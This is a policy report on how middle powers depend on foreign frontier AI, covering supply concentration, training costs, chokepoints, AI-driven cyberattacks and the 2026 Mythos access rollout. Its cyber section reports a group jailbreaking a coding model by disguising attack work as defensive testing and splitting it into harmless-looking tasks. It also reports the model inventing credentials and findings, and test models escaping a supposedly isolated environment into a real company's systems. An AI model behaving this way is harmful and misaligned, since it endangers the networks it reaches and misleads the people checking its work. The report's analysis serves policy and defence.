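# Middle Powers and Foreign Frontier AI: Dependence, Jobs and Cyber Risk

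## Middle powers and why they buy frontier AI from abroad

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the leading versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. American and Chinese companies train nearly all of them. Almost all users in other countries, such as a bank in Mumbai or a ministry in Paris, get a frontier model from a foreign provider, the company that trains the model and sells or grants access to it.

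Governments worry more about importing frontier AI than about importing most other things their countries cannot make, for two reasons. A foreign company, or the government whose laws it must follow, can cut off the supply at short notice. AI can also harm a country through cyberattacks or job losses, even if nobody there buys it.

### Who counts as a middle power

A middle power in AI is a country with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in building frontier models, such as France, India, Japan or the United Kingdom. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, uses a similar definition but adds that a middle power also tries to influence how others develop and govern AI. It chose its cases partly by whether a country had a national AI plan, so Thailand and Vietnam qualify. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is mostly about Europe,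 Japan and South Korea. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) uses a simpler division between producer states, in practice the United States and China, and all other states, which are dependent to varying degrees.

The dispute matters because the label covers countries with very different options. Brookings reports a count by South Korea's science ministry in which American developers produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight. South Korea is far behind the United States, but it has engineers who have already built such models. Europe is also hard to classify, because its governments together have the money and market of a large power but compete over where the computers should be and whose company should lead.

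### What a buyer actually buys

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists several layers in the supply of AI, namely energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. A buyer that is independent at one layer can still depend wholly on suppliers at another.

Developers train and run AI on specialised chips, which together with their power and buildings are called compute. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026), American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and factories in Taiwan make nearly all the advanced ones. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main alternative, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Middle powers are stronger in chipmaking supplies. European, Japanese and South Korean firms provide lithography machines, wafers and high-bandwidth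 memory, all of which are essential for making the chips. But middle powers still buy the finished chips from American companies. Noetra, a Japanese consortium building models for robots, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors.

Ownership of data centres is just as lopsided. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some new capacity is being built in middle powers. France is developing a very large AI campus with Nvidia and an Abu Dhabi state fund, and Britain is expanding its public supercomputers. A data centre on French soil gives the French state a say over the site, its power supply and its operator, but the chips inside may still have needed an American export licence.

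The valuable asset at the model layer is a file of learned numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. The leading American companies keep their weights private. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs, and these open-weight models give buyers a fallback. France has its own model company, Mistral. Britain had DeepMind until Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. Chatham House treats the sale as the standard example of a middle power growing a company and then failing to keep it.

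Most customers pay for cloud access. Running a trained model is called inference, and with a closed model it happens on the provider's machines or a cloud company's. An accountant in Osaka, for example, sends a question to a data centre and gets an answer back through an interface called an API, without ever holding a copy of the model. Microsoft, Google and Amazon dominate this trade too. Because they are American companies, US authorities can compel them to hand over data under the CLOUD Act of 2018. Chatham House counts this risk among the reasons governments want their own clouds.

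Local firms do best in applications. India has Bhashini, a public translation service for its many languages, and Sarvam, a company that trains Indian-language models. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, still find India dependent on foreigners for chip design and for the cloud that runs inference. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes a general pattern in which America's foreign partners decide how to configure a system and which rules govern its use, while the underlying chips, models and cloud stay American. A British law firm that pays a British software company for a contract-checking tool may also be indirectly paying an American model provider and, through it, Nvidia.

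### How concentrated supply is, and how anyone knows

The most quoted numbers come from the Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. "Sovereign AI" means national control over some part of AI, whether chips, data centres, models, data or the rules for use. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's summary page, as updated in August 2026, reports that 90% of the compute for developing and deploying frontier AI is in the United States and China, and that companies from those two countries built "virtually all" of the top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the first edition, from April 2026, as finding that companies from the two countries built all of the top fifty models and that about 70% of national projects had a foreign partner. The share of projects with a foreign partner has since fallen to 63%. American companies are involved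 in four-fifths of those projects, or about half of all national projects.

The 90% figure is less certain than it looks. CNAS took it from Epoch AI, which found in May 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters and China 15%. The underlying dataset covered an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, and Epoch AI has since retired it, though the group thought the country shares were broadly representative. The Tony Blair Institute's split of 75% and 15% comes from the same source, so it doesn't independently confirm the CNAS figure. The figure also records where machines are rather than who owns them, so a Microsoft data centre in Europe counts as European. On balance, the United States probably controls a larger share of capacity than it hosts. The model ranking has an even narrower basis. CNAS uses LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors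 vote between answers from anonymous models. The votes measure which answers people like in a chat and are a poor guide to other abilities, such as finding software flaws.

The project count is CNAS's own work, and its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) methodology is unusually explicit. CNAS leaves out the United States and China. To get in, a project must pass three tests:

- The government backs it with a documented instrument, such as a contract or a law, and with a material contribution, such as money, land or computing time.
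- It has an explicit aim of treating domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset, for security, the economy or culture.
- It involves substantive work on infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the floor is $2 million of government money for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and data.

Infrastructure must also be located in the country or its region, and the project must date from December 2022 or later. By mid-2026, 184 projects in 67 countries had met the criteria, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). India had the most, with 11.

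The CNAS index excludes contracts that mainly buy ready-made AI access. A ministry that pays an American company for API access therefore does not appear in it, though this is the plainest form of dependence. As a result, the index records what governments do about dependence but is a poor measure of how dependent they are.

Second, "partner" is supposed to include any company whose technology the project critically needs, even without a formal partnership, but the entries don't apply this definition consistently. A.X K1, a South Korean model led by SK Telecom, has eleven listed partners, all Korean, yet the same entry says the consortium trained the model on as many as 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips. If CNAS computes its partner share from that list, A.X K1 is among the 37% of projects with no disclosed foreign partner. The fall from about 70% to 63% in the share with one may then reflect more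 local companies leading projects that still use American hardware. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to escape American clouds moves the exposure from one layer to another.

The projects also vary widely in size. The index lists a $4.2 million computing grant in Cape Town and a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi as single entries. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and outside the top ten spenders, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

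### Why money alone does not close the gap

A few hundred million dollars is enough to train a good model, but it is hard to keep up with the frontier as training costs rise. Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of a frontier training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI later estimated growth of 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

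Suppose a government starts a $500 million training programme and wants to keep pace for three years. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, the programme will cost about $6.9 billion in year three ($500 million × 2.4³). If they grow 3.5 times a year, it will cost about $21 billion ($500 million × 3.5³).

| Yearly growth | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | $0.5bn | $1.2bn | $2.9bn | $6.9bn | $11.5bn |
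| 3.5-fold | $0.5bn | $1.8bn | $6.1bn | $21.4bn | $29.8bn |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, still estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so the 3.5-fold row is current and the answer stays at $21 billion. The 2.4-fold row is now mainly of historical interest. The 3.5-fold figure also roughly matches Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows 5-fold a year and the performance each dollar buys grows 1.49-fold, since 5 divided by 1.49 is about 3.4.

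Anthropic's spending resembles that of this imaginary government. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion, or close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The comparison isn't exact, because the later sum includes the machines that serve paying customers. The important difference is that customers and investors pay for Anthropic's growth, while a government programme without a product that people buy abroad has to ask taxpayers each year for three and a half times as much as the year before.

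The trend cannot continue forever, because training runs that grow 5-fold a year must take an ever larger share of the chip supply. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The share can still grow for some time, since Epoch AI thinks most AI compute does not yet go to frontier AI. The $21 billion figure assumes the present trend continues, and a slowdown would reduce it considerably.

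The next obstacle is power, and getting enough of it to one place soon enough is a harder problem than its price. Woodward and Rogoyski note that European industry pays roughly double the American price for electricity, but Cottier and colleagues put energy at just 2–6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so doubling the price would add only a few per cent to the bill. A one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends hold, the leading machine of 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and nine gigawatts.

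Talent is another obstacle. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of development costs, and the few who have trained frontier models can choose where they work. Chatham House notes that after the sale of DeepMind, British AI specialists steadily left for the United States or moved from universities into companies. Woodward and Rogoyski also point to the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how, "which money alone does not buy". On the evidence, this is the weakest of the four obstacles. They also cite a leaked 2023 Google memo arguing that the leading laboratories had "no moat", and Chinese developers have since come close to the frontier with much less compute than American ones. Know-how does seem to spread, but it moves with people, so this is of little help to a country that is losing them.

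The United Arab Emirates comes closest to showing what a country can achieve in AI with money alone. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 but still relies on American chips, subject to American export conditions.

Algorithmic progress does favour latecomers. Better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 cost single-digit millions to match in 2026. A determined government can always afford last year's model, or one from a few years back, and that is good enough for many jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, and got better translations of its confidential documents than from a model by Meta. It is much less clear that an older model is good enough for cyber defence, where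 the attacker may be using this year's.

### How states use chokepoints

The standard account of how a government gains the power to cut off customers in friendly countries is *Weaponized interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that global economic networks tend to grow unevenly, because new members join where the existing members already are, and a few hubs end up with most of the connections. A state can turn a hub into a weapon if it has effective legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority.

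Such a state can watch what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies used SWIFT data to trace terrorist groups' funding. In 2012, as Lawfare recounts, the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks.

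Frontier AI meets both conditions. American law binds American providers, and the US export control system requires companies to get a government licence before supplying certain goods or technology to foreigners. In June 2026, the US government's use of that system led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw two models from all users. China could restrict its own companies' models in the same way. Surveillance is also possible because every API request passes through the provider's machines.

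The analogy with SWIFT is imperfect, because a bank cannot switch to a rival network when the other banks are on SWIFT, whereas a company that loses one AI model can switch to another, often quite quickly. AI is still a chokepoint because nearly all the good substitutes come from companies subject to the same two governments. A second American supplier therefore protects a French hospital if the first goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but does little to protect it from a US government decision that covers all American suppliers.

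Farrell and Newman also ask how targeted states respond, and Europe's response to US control of GPS is one example. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though allied, paid for its own system, Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski expect coercion over AI to likewise encourage countries to leave their foreign suppliers. But Europe could build Galileo once and then maintain it, because the requirements for satellite navigation were fairly stable. To keep its own model at the frontier, a country has to meet a cost that more than triples every year.

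Middle powers hold some chokepoints of their own, in lithography and memory. Brookings advises against using them as threats, arguing that this would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology, which gives Washington some control over part of this leverage.

### Dependence and exposure are different problems

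Access dependence is reliance on a capability that a foreign company or government can withdraw, ration or reprice. Harm exposure is the damage AI can do to a country regardless of how much AI it builds or uses. A country can have either without the other.

| | Low harm exposure | High harm exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Low access dependence | A farming economy with few networked services and little use of AI | The United States, whose own companies train the models and whose hospitals attackers can still hit |
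| High access dependence | A small state whose officials rely on a foreign model for translation, with little online to attack and few office jobs to lose | The United Kingdom, which relies on American models and has a networked, office-based economy |

The United States is the clearest case of a country that is exposed to AI's risks without depending on foreign AI. It trains the best models in the world, but a criminal can still use one against an American hospital. Poorer countries can also be exposed without being dependent, though for different reasons. Ransomware pushed Costa Rica into a national emergency in 2022, before AI could run such attacks, and the attackers could strike regardless of what the country bought. Similarly, if an American insurer automates its claims department and cancels a contract with a firm in Bengaluru, Indian workers lose out even if their employer has never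 paid for an AI model.

The low-exposure examples in the table are invented, and it is hard to name a real middle power with such low exposure. Countries influential enough to count as middle powers have banks, power grids and office workers, so they are exposed to cyberattacks and job losses.

Access dependence and harm exposure need different remedies. Running an open-weight model in a domestic data centre reduces access dependence, but hospital networks still need patching to reduce harm exposure. The two problems overlap in defence. If the best tool for finding flaws in a country's software is a foreign model, losing access to it also raises exposure, because attackers can still use stolen accounts or open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as ending up on the wrong side of both flows.

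## AI-run cyberattacks on countries that build no frontier models

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, noticed that someone was using its coding tool to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which Anthropic published that November, attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly thirty organisations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

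Until then, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, hackers had mostly used AI models as assistants, for example to write better phishing emails. This group had the model run much of the operation. It passed the work off as defensive security testing for legitimate firms and split it into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as exploring networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours on a stage that took its human operator two to ten minutes to review. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary and freely available, so the novelty was how much one small team could do at once.

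The model also exaggerated its findings and made things up. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic described this at the time as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude. It inferred the 80–90% from patterns such as the volume and speed of requests, and it named neither the victims nor their countries. Outsiders therefore can't check the number of break-ins or tell whether any were in France, India, Japan or the United Kingdom. Anthropic also sells AI for defence, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect AI companies of publicising the dangers of their products partly to attract investment. Still, the core of the account is believable, because Anthropic would probably have left out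 the invented results and the low success rate if it had only wanted to advertise.

The warning came from an American company, which banned the accounts and notified victims and authorities over about ten days. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider could have noticed its activity.

Providers can also cause intrusions by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face, while running with reduced safeguards in what OpenAI believed was an isolated test environment.

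### What British tests found

Britain trains no frontier models, but two of its public bodies have published much of the best evidence on how well these models can carry out cyberattacks. They are the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is the government's cyber defence agency, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models. AISI can test some models before release only because foreign developers grant it access.

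In March 2026 the NCSC reported that the best public models, working without human help, completed more than half of a realistic attack on a simulated company network, but none finished it. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one from eighteen months earlier, when models had made almost no progress. A full attempt cost about £65. Woodward and Rogoyski, who summarise the findings, add that the models performed much worse at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at operations that required managing several processes at once. The models were also "noisy", meaning that defenders could detect their activity fairly easily.

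The finding that no model could finish held for only a few weeks. In April, an Anthropic model completed a 32-step simulated attack called The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. The next best model completed 16 steps on average. The March results probably came from the same network, since the NCSC's £65 is close to the $85 that AISI gives for a full-length run.

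AISI also tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every 8 months by AISI's November 2025 estimate and every 4.7 months by its February 2026 estimate. The spring models then beat both trends and solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI had few tasks hard enough to measure them.

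AISI therefore built harder networks. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models in its title solved the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, never did.

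| Published in 2026 | Simulated network | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| March | Company network, probably The Last Ones | Over half the attack, never all of it |
| April | The Last Ones, weakly defended | Complete in 3 of 10 runs |
| May | The Last Ones, weakly defended | Complete in 6 of 10 runs |
| December | Zero Energy, stronger controls | Complete in 12 of 12 runs |

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out some important limits of the December result. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The sample was also small. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but at the 95% confidence level its true success rate could be as low as about 74%, which would still be a huge change from March.

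Results are more modest when the security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on its "Hard" challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

Criminals could gain the capabilities AISI found with safeguards disabled, because open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones and anyone can remove their safeguards. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that the open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, criminals could be running something like GPT-6.2 Astra on their own machines by about the middle of 2027. AISI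 warns that it may not hold, because no open-weight model had yet matched the spring 2026 jump when AISI got these results.

### Why cheap attempts hurt the weakest most

The price of an attempt means little without the success rate. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of one success is C / p. AISI's comparison of open and closed models has prices for both on the same tests:

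| Closed model / open-weight model | Full-length run on The Last Ones | Short task that both models always solve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / GLM-5.2 | $85 / $46 | $15.17 / $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 / DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 / $1.19 | $12.50 / $0.28 |

On the short tasks p is 1, so the price of an attempt is also the price of a success, and DeepSeek V4-Pro is about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5. (AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker's real costs could differ.)

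DeepSeek V4-Pro fails more often than Opus 4.5 on longer attacks, but each run costs one seventy-first as much, so it is cheaper per success unless its success rate is more than 71 times lower. For example, if Opus 4.5 broke into a network half the time, at $170 per success, DeepSeek V4-Pro would match that price by succeeding about once in 140 attempts. The lower price doesn't help if the model never succeeds, however, and on The Last Ones DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was behind the frontier even at its release.

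With the newest models, p is close to 1 even on a harder network. Thesis9 puts GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 in computing. The average run presumably cost more.

C / p leaves out two things: someone may have to check the results, as the operators did in 2025, and every noisy failure risks alerting the target or losing an account. Both matter a lot to a spy agency that wants to stay hidden inside one particular ministry, but much less to a criminal who is attacking thousands of strangers and doesn't care which ones he breaks into.

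A criminal will attack when p × V is greater than C, where p is the chance of success, V is what a successful break-in is worth to the criminal, and C is the cost of the attempt. Suppose a town council would pay a £5,000 ransom and an attack on it has a one in ten chance of working, so that an attempt is worth £500 on average. An expert who needs 20 hours at £50 an hour would spend £1,000, which is too much to justify the attack, but an AI run costing £65 would be worthwhile. (The ransom, the odds and the hourly rate are invented.) Many small organisations have been safe mainly because skilled attackers had more profitable uses for their time, and cheap attempts remove that protection.

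Old systems make this worse because they raise p, and a small security team is less likely to notice the noise. Murphy and Stone (2025), cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, call such bodies "trailing-edge organisations", which face attackers strengthened by AI but lack the money and staff to defend themselves with it.

Cheap attempts also make security measures less of a deterrent. When attacks were expensive, a measure that cut an attacker's success rate from 50% to 1% would usually send the attacker elsewhere. At $1.19 a run, a 1% success rate means each success costs $119 on average, which an attacker can easily afford.

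### Attacks outside the laboratory

For most of 2026, tests showed fast progress, but the number of real attacks seemed barely to change. In September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). In early November, exploitation had still not risen to match, though the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was warning that it would, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

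Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had hit organisations in several sectors with software frameworks that let AI agents carry out the work. Security testers had built these frameworks for legitimate use. The two November statements can both be true. AI-assisted attacks may have replaced some that people used to run by hand, or the rise may have been too recent to show up in the earlier count.

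The NCSC says these attacks are getting cheaper largely because of the frameworks, cheap open models and illegal resellers of API access. A producer state can do little about any of these by cutting off foreign customers, and the victims' governments can't do much about them either.

AI use is documented in the 2025 espionage campaign, where the provider had the records, and in the British cases since September, where the NCSC has named the frameworks involved. It is slightly less certain in the October 2026 intrusion at the European Commission, where one of the same frameworks was reportedly used. In other breaches, AI use is usually presumed. An unusually fast attack on many targets at once may come from an AI agent, but ordinary automated tools can look similar, and only recovered software or a provider's records would confirm which was used.

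The financial damage is even harder to estimate. Anthropic gave no figure for its victims' losses, and the NCSC's November warning, as Martin reports it, covers incidents rather than money. National loss totals alone can't show how much damage AI caused, because losses were already rising before AI could run attacks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the International Monetary Fund's 2024 finding that the size of extreme cyber losses had quadrupled since 2017. AI played almost no part in that increase. Attributing a later rise in British or Japanese losses to AI would require knowing which attacks used it and how many of those would have happened anyway.

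### Whether attackers gain more than defenders

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker loses very little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets an agent act on its own network has to be sure it won't shut down something patients need. Chismon says autonomous defence systems are not yet mature enough to rely on.

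Woodward and Rogoyski summarise Rebecca Slayton (2017), a scholar of science and technology studies, as arguing that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on what it costs each side to build and manage an organisation capable of attack or defence, costs that vary between organisations. Slayton rejected as too simple the older argument that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to guard everything.

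AI has made it cheap to find flaws, which is one part of defence. In one AISI project, a frontier model found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user of a computing system reach other users' data. Finding it cost under £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in time for it to be fixed before attackers exploited it. Horne says major software companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update.

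Organisations still have to test fixes, take systems offline to install them and sometimes replace equipment that its maker no longer supports, and AI has done much less to reduce this work than to speed up the discovery of flaws. A bank with a large security team therefore gets safer software, while a clinic on an unsupported system gets no fix even as attackers get better at finding its flaws. IBM has found that breaches cost organisations that use AI extensively in security over $2 million less on average, but those organisations were probably richer and better run to begin with.

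There is good evidence that basic security still stops most attacks. The NCSC says best practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it has seen, and that none of the weaknesses were new. The 2025 and 2026 attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski review exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Even the frontier models that accidentally reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026 mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The British government therefore recommends the same precautions against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

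This evidence has two weaknesses. First, many organisations don't take the steps that would prevent the "preventable" attacks. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to flaws that have been there for years. Second, the attacks seen so far mostly used weaker models than the best ones in the tests. Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in the summer that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". The models' success on Zero Energy, which had decent controls and no planted route, puts that in doubt. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that frontier models change the risk for all organisations.

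Unlike Zero Energy, a well-run network has people watching it. The frameworks now in use are still noisy, as the models were in March, so a competent team has a fair chance of catching them, although the NCSC expects that later ones may be built for stealth. Chismon is probably right about the next year or two for organisations with old systems and few security staff. The question is open for large, well-staffed organisations, which may well have the advantage over attackers.

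A middle power has a good deal of control over how vulnerable it is to these attacks. Patching, replacing old systems and hiring people to watch networks take money and time, but they don't require a frontier model or anyone's permission. Searching for unknown flaws is the exception, because the best tools for it are foreign.

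## The 2026 Mythos rollout: who could use the best cyber defence tool first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to about fifty organisations instead of putting it on sale, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. All the partners it named were American, and banks and regulators in other countries spent the spring trying to get access.

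### What Mythos Preview could do

According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human steering. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another flaw was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine.

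The Linux case best shows why Anthropic held the model back. A flaw is harmless until somebody writes an exploit, a piece of code that uses it to break in, and writing a good one has usually taken rare skill. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that their greatest concern from Anthropic's internal tests was the model's ability to build exploits and join them into complete attacks. Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted to block this, and it planned to test new ones on a less dangerous model first.

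Mythos Preview, the model that finished The Last Ones in April, also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. Before April 2025, no model could solve any of them. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation of industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so nobody learned much about how it would handle the industrial equipment.

The security writer Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders would need to check. AISI's exercises don't settle this, because they mostly measure how well a model breaks into prepared systems, not how well it finds unknown flaws in real software. Mythos Preview was better at breaking in, averaging six more steps on The Last Ones than the next best model, but its lead didn't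 last long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also beat AISI's trend that spring, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported.

### How Anthropic chose the first users

Anthropic named eleven partners in its access programme, Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted about forty organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million of free use.

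Anthropic published no scoring system, but it reasoned that these organisations' software makes up a very large part of what attackers everywhere can target. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the next round of members in June, estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

That is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with few members, and having fewer members leaves fewer places to steal access from. It also favours countries that export software. A benefits system used by every resident of France or Britain would reach only about 70 million people. Such a system could still qualify, because the 100 million figure was an estimate and not an entry requirement, but it would rank well below a web browser.

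American institutions were not guaranteed access either. In April, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. The Fed itself then had no access for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026).

### When access reached other countries

American bank executives said on the record that their banks had Mythos, but most of what is known about foreign banks' access comes from plans and unnamed sources. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Sims, Azhar and Bautzer, 2026) reports the American confirmations, and also that senior bankers and regulators in Europe knew of no European institution with access. An Anthropic executive promised access for British banks in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within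 the Next Week* (2026). Three anonymous sources described the plan for banks in the rest of Europe in Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven named American partners, about 40 other organisations | Anthropic announced access; many partners had used the model for weeks | Confirmed use |
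| Mid-April | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley | Chief executives told analysts they had access | Confirmed access |
| Mid-April | Bank of America, Citigroup | Internal testing | Use, according to unnamed sources |
| 16 April | British financial institutions | Anthropic promised access within a week | Announcement |
| 20 April | European banks | Senior sources knew of none with access | Reported absence |
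| 21 April | European and British banks | Access due in days or weeks | Plan, according to unnamed sources |
| May | Japan's three largest banks | Access expected after a visit by the US Treasury secretary | Expectation |
| 2 June | About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, reportedly including India and France | Anthropic widened the programme | Announcement |

The 150 organisations in the June entry were not all foreign, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined to name them. The country list comes from the Financial Times, as reported by the Indian magazine Business Today, and includes fourteen countries, among them France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. According to CPO Magazine, Samsung, SK Telecom, NATO and South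 Korea's internet security agency confirmed that they would join, but this does not show that they had started using the model.

Later that month, a US directive led Anthropic to temporarily withdraw the successor model, Mythos 5. Foreign members may therefore have had stable access for only a few weeks before it changed again.

### What governments and banks did while they waited

By early June, many organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

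Asia Insurance Post's *RBI in talks with global regulators, banks to review Mythos risks* (2026) describes two weeks of talks between India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), and other regulators, in particular the US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England. The RBI was also considering approaching Anthropic directly. The Fed could tell the RBI about the American warnings but little about the tool, since the Fed did not have it either.

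The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main retail payment systems, joined a few banks in asking for early access to look for flaws before a wider release. One source doubted that the request would succeed. The model ran on tightly controlled servers in the United States, and since 2018 the RBI has required payment companies to keep transaction data only on servers in India. The rule covers payment data, so sending source code abroad for a scan might be allowed, but testing a live payment system would be harder to reconcile with the rule.

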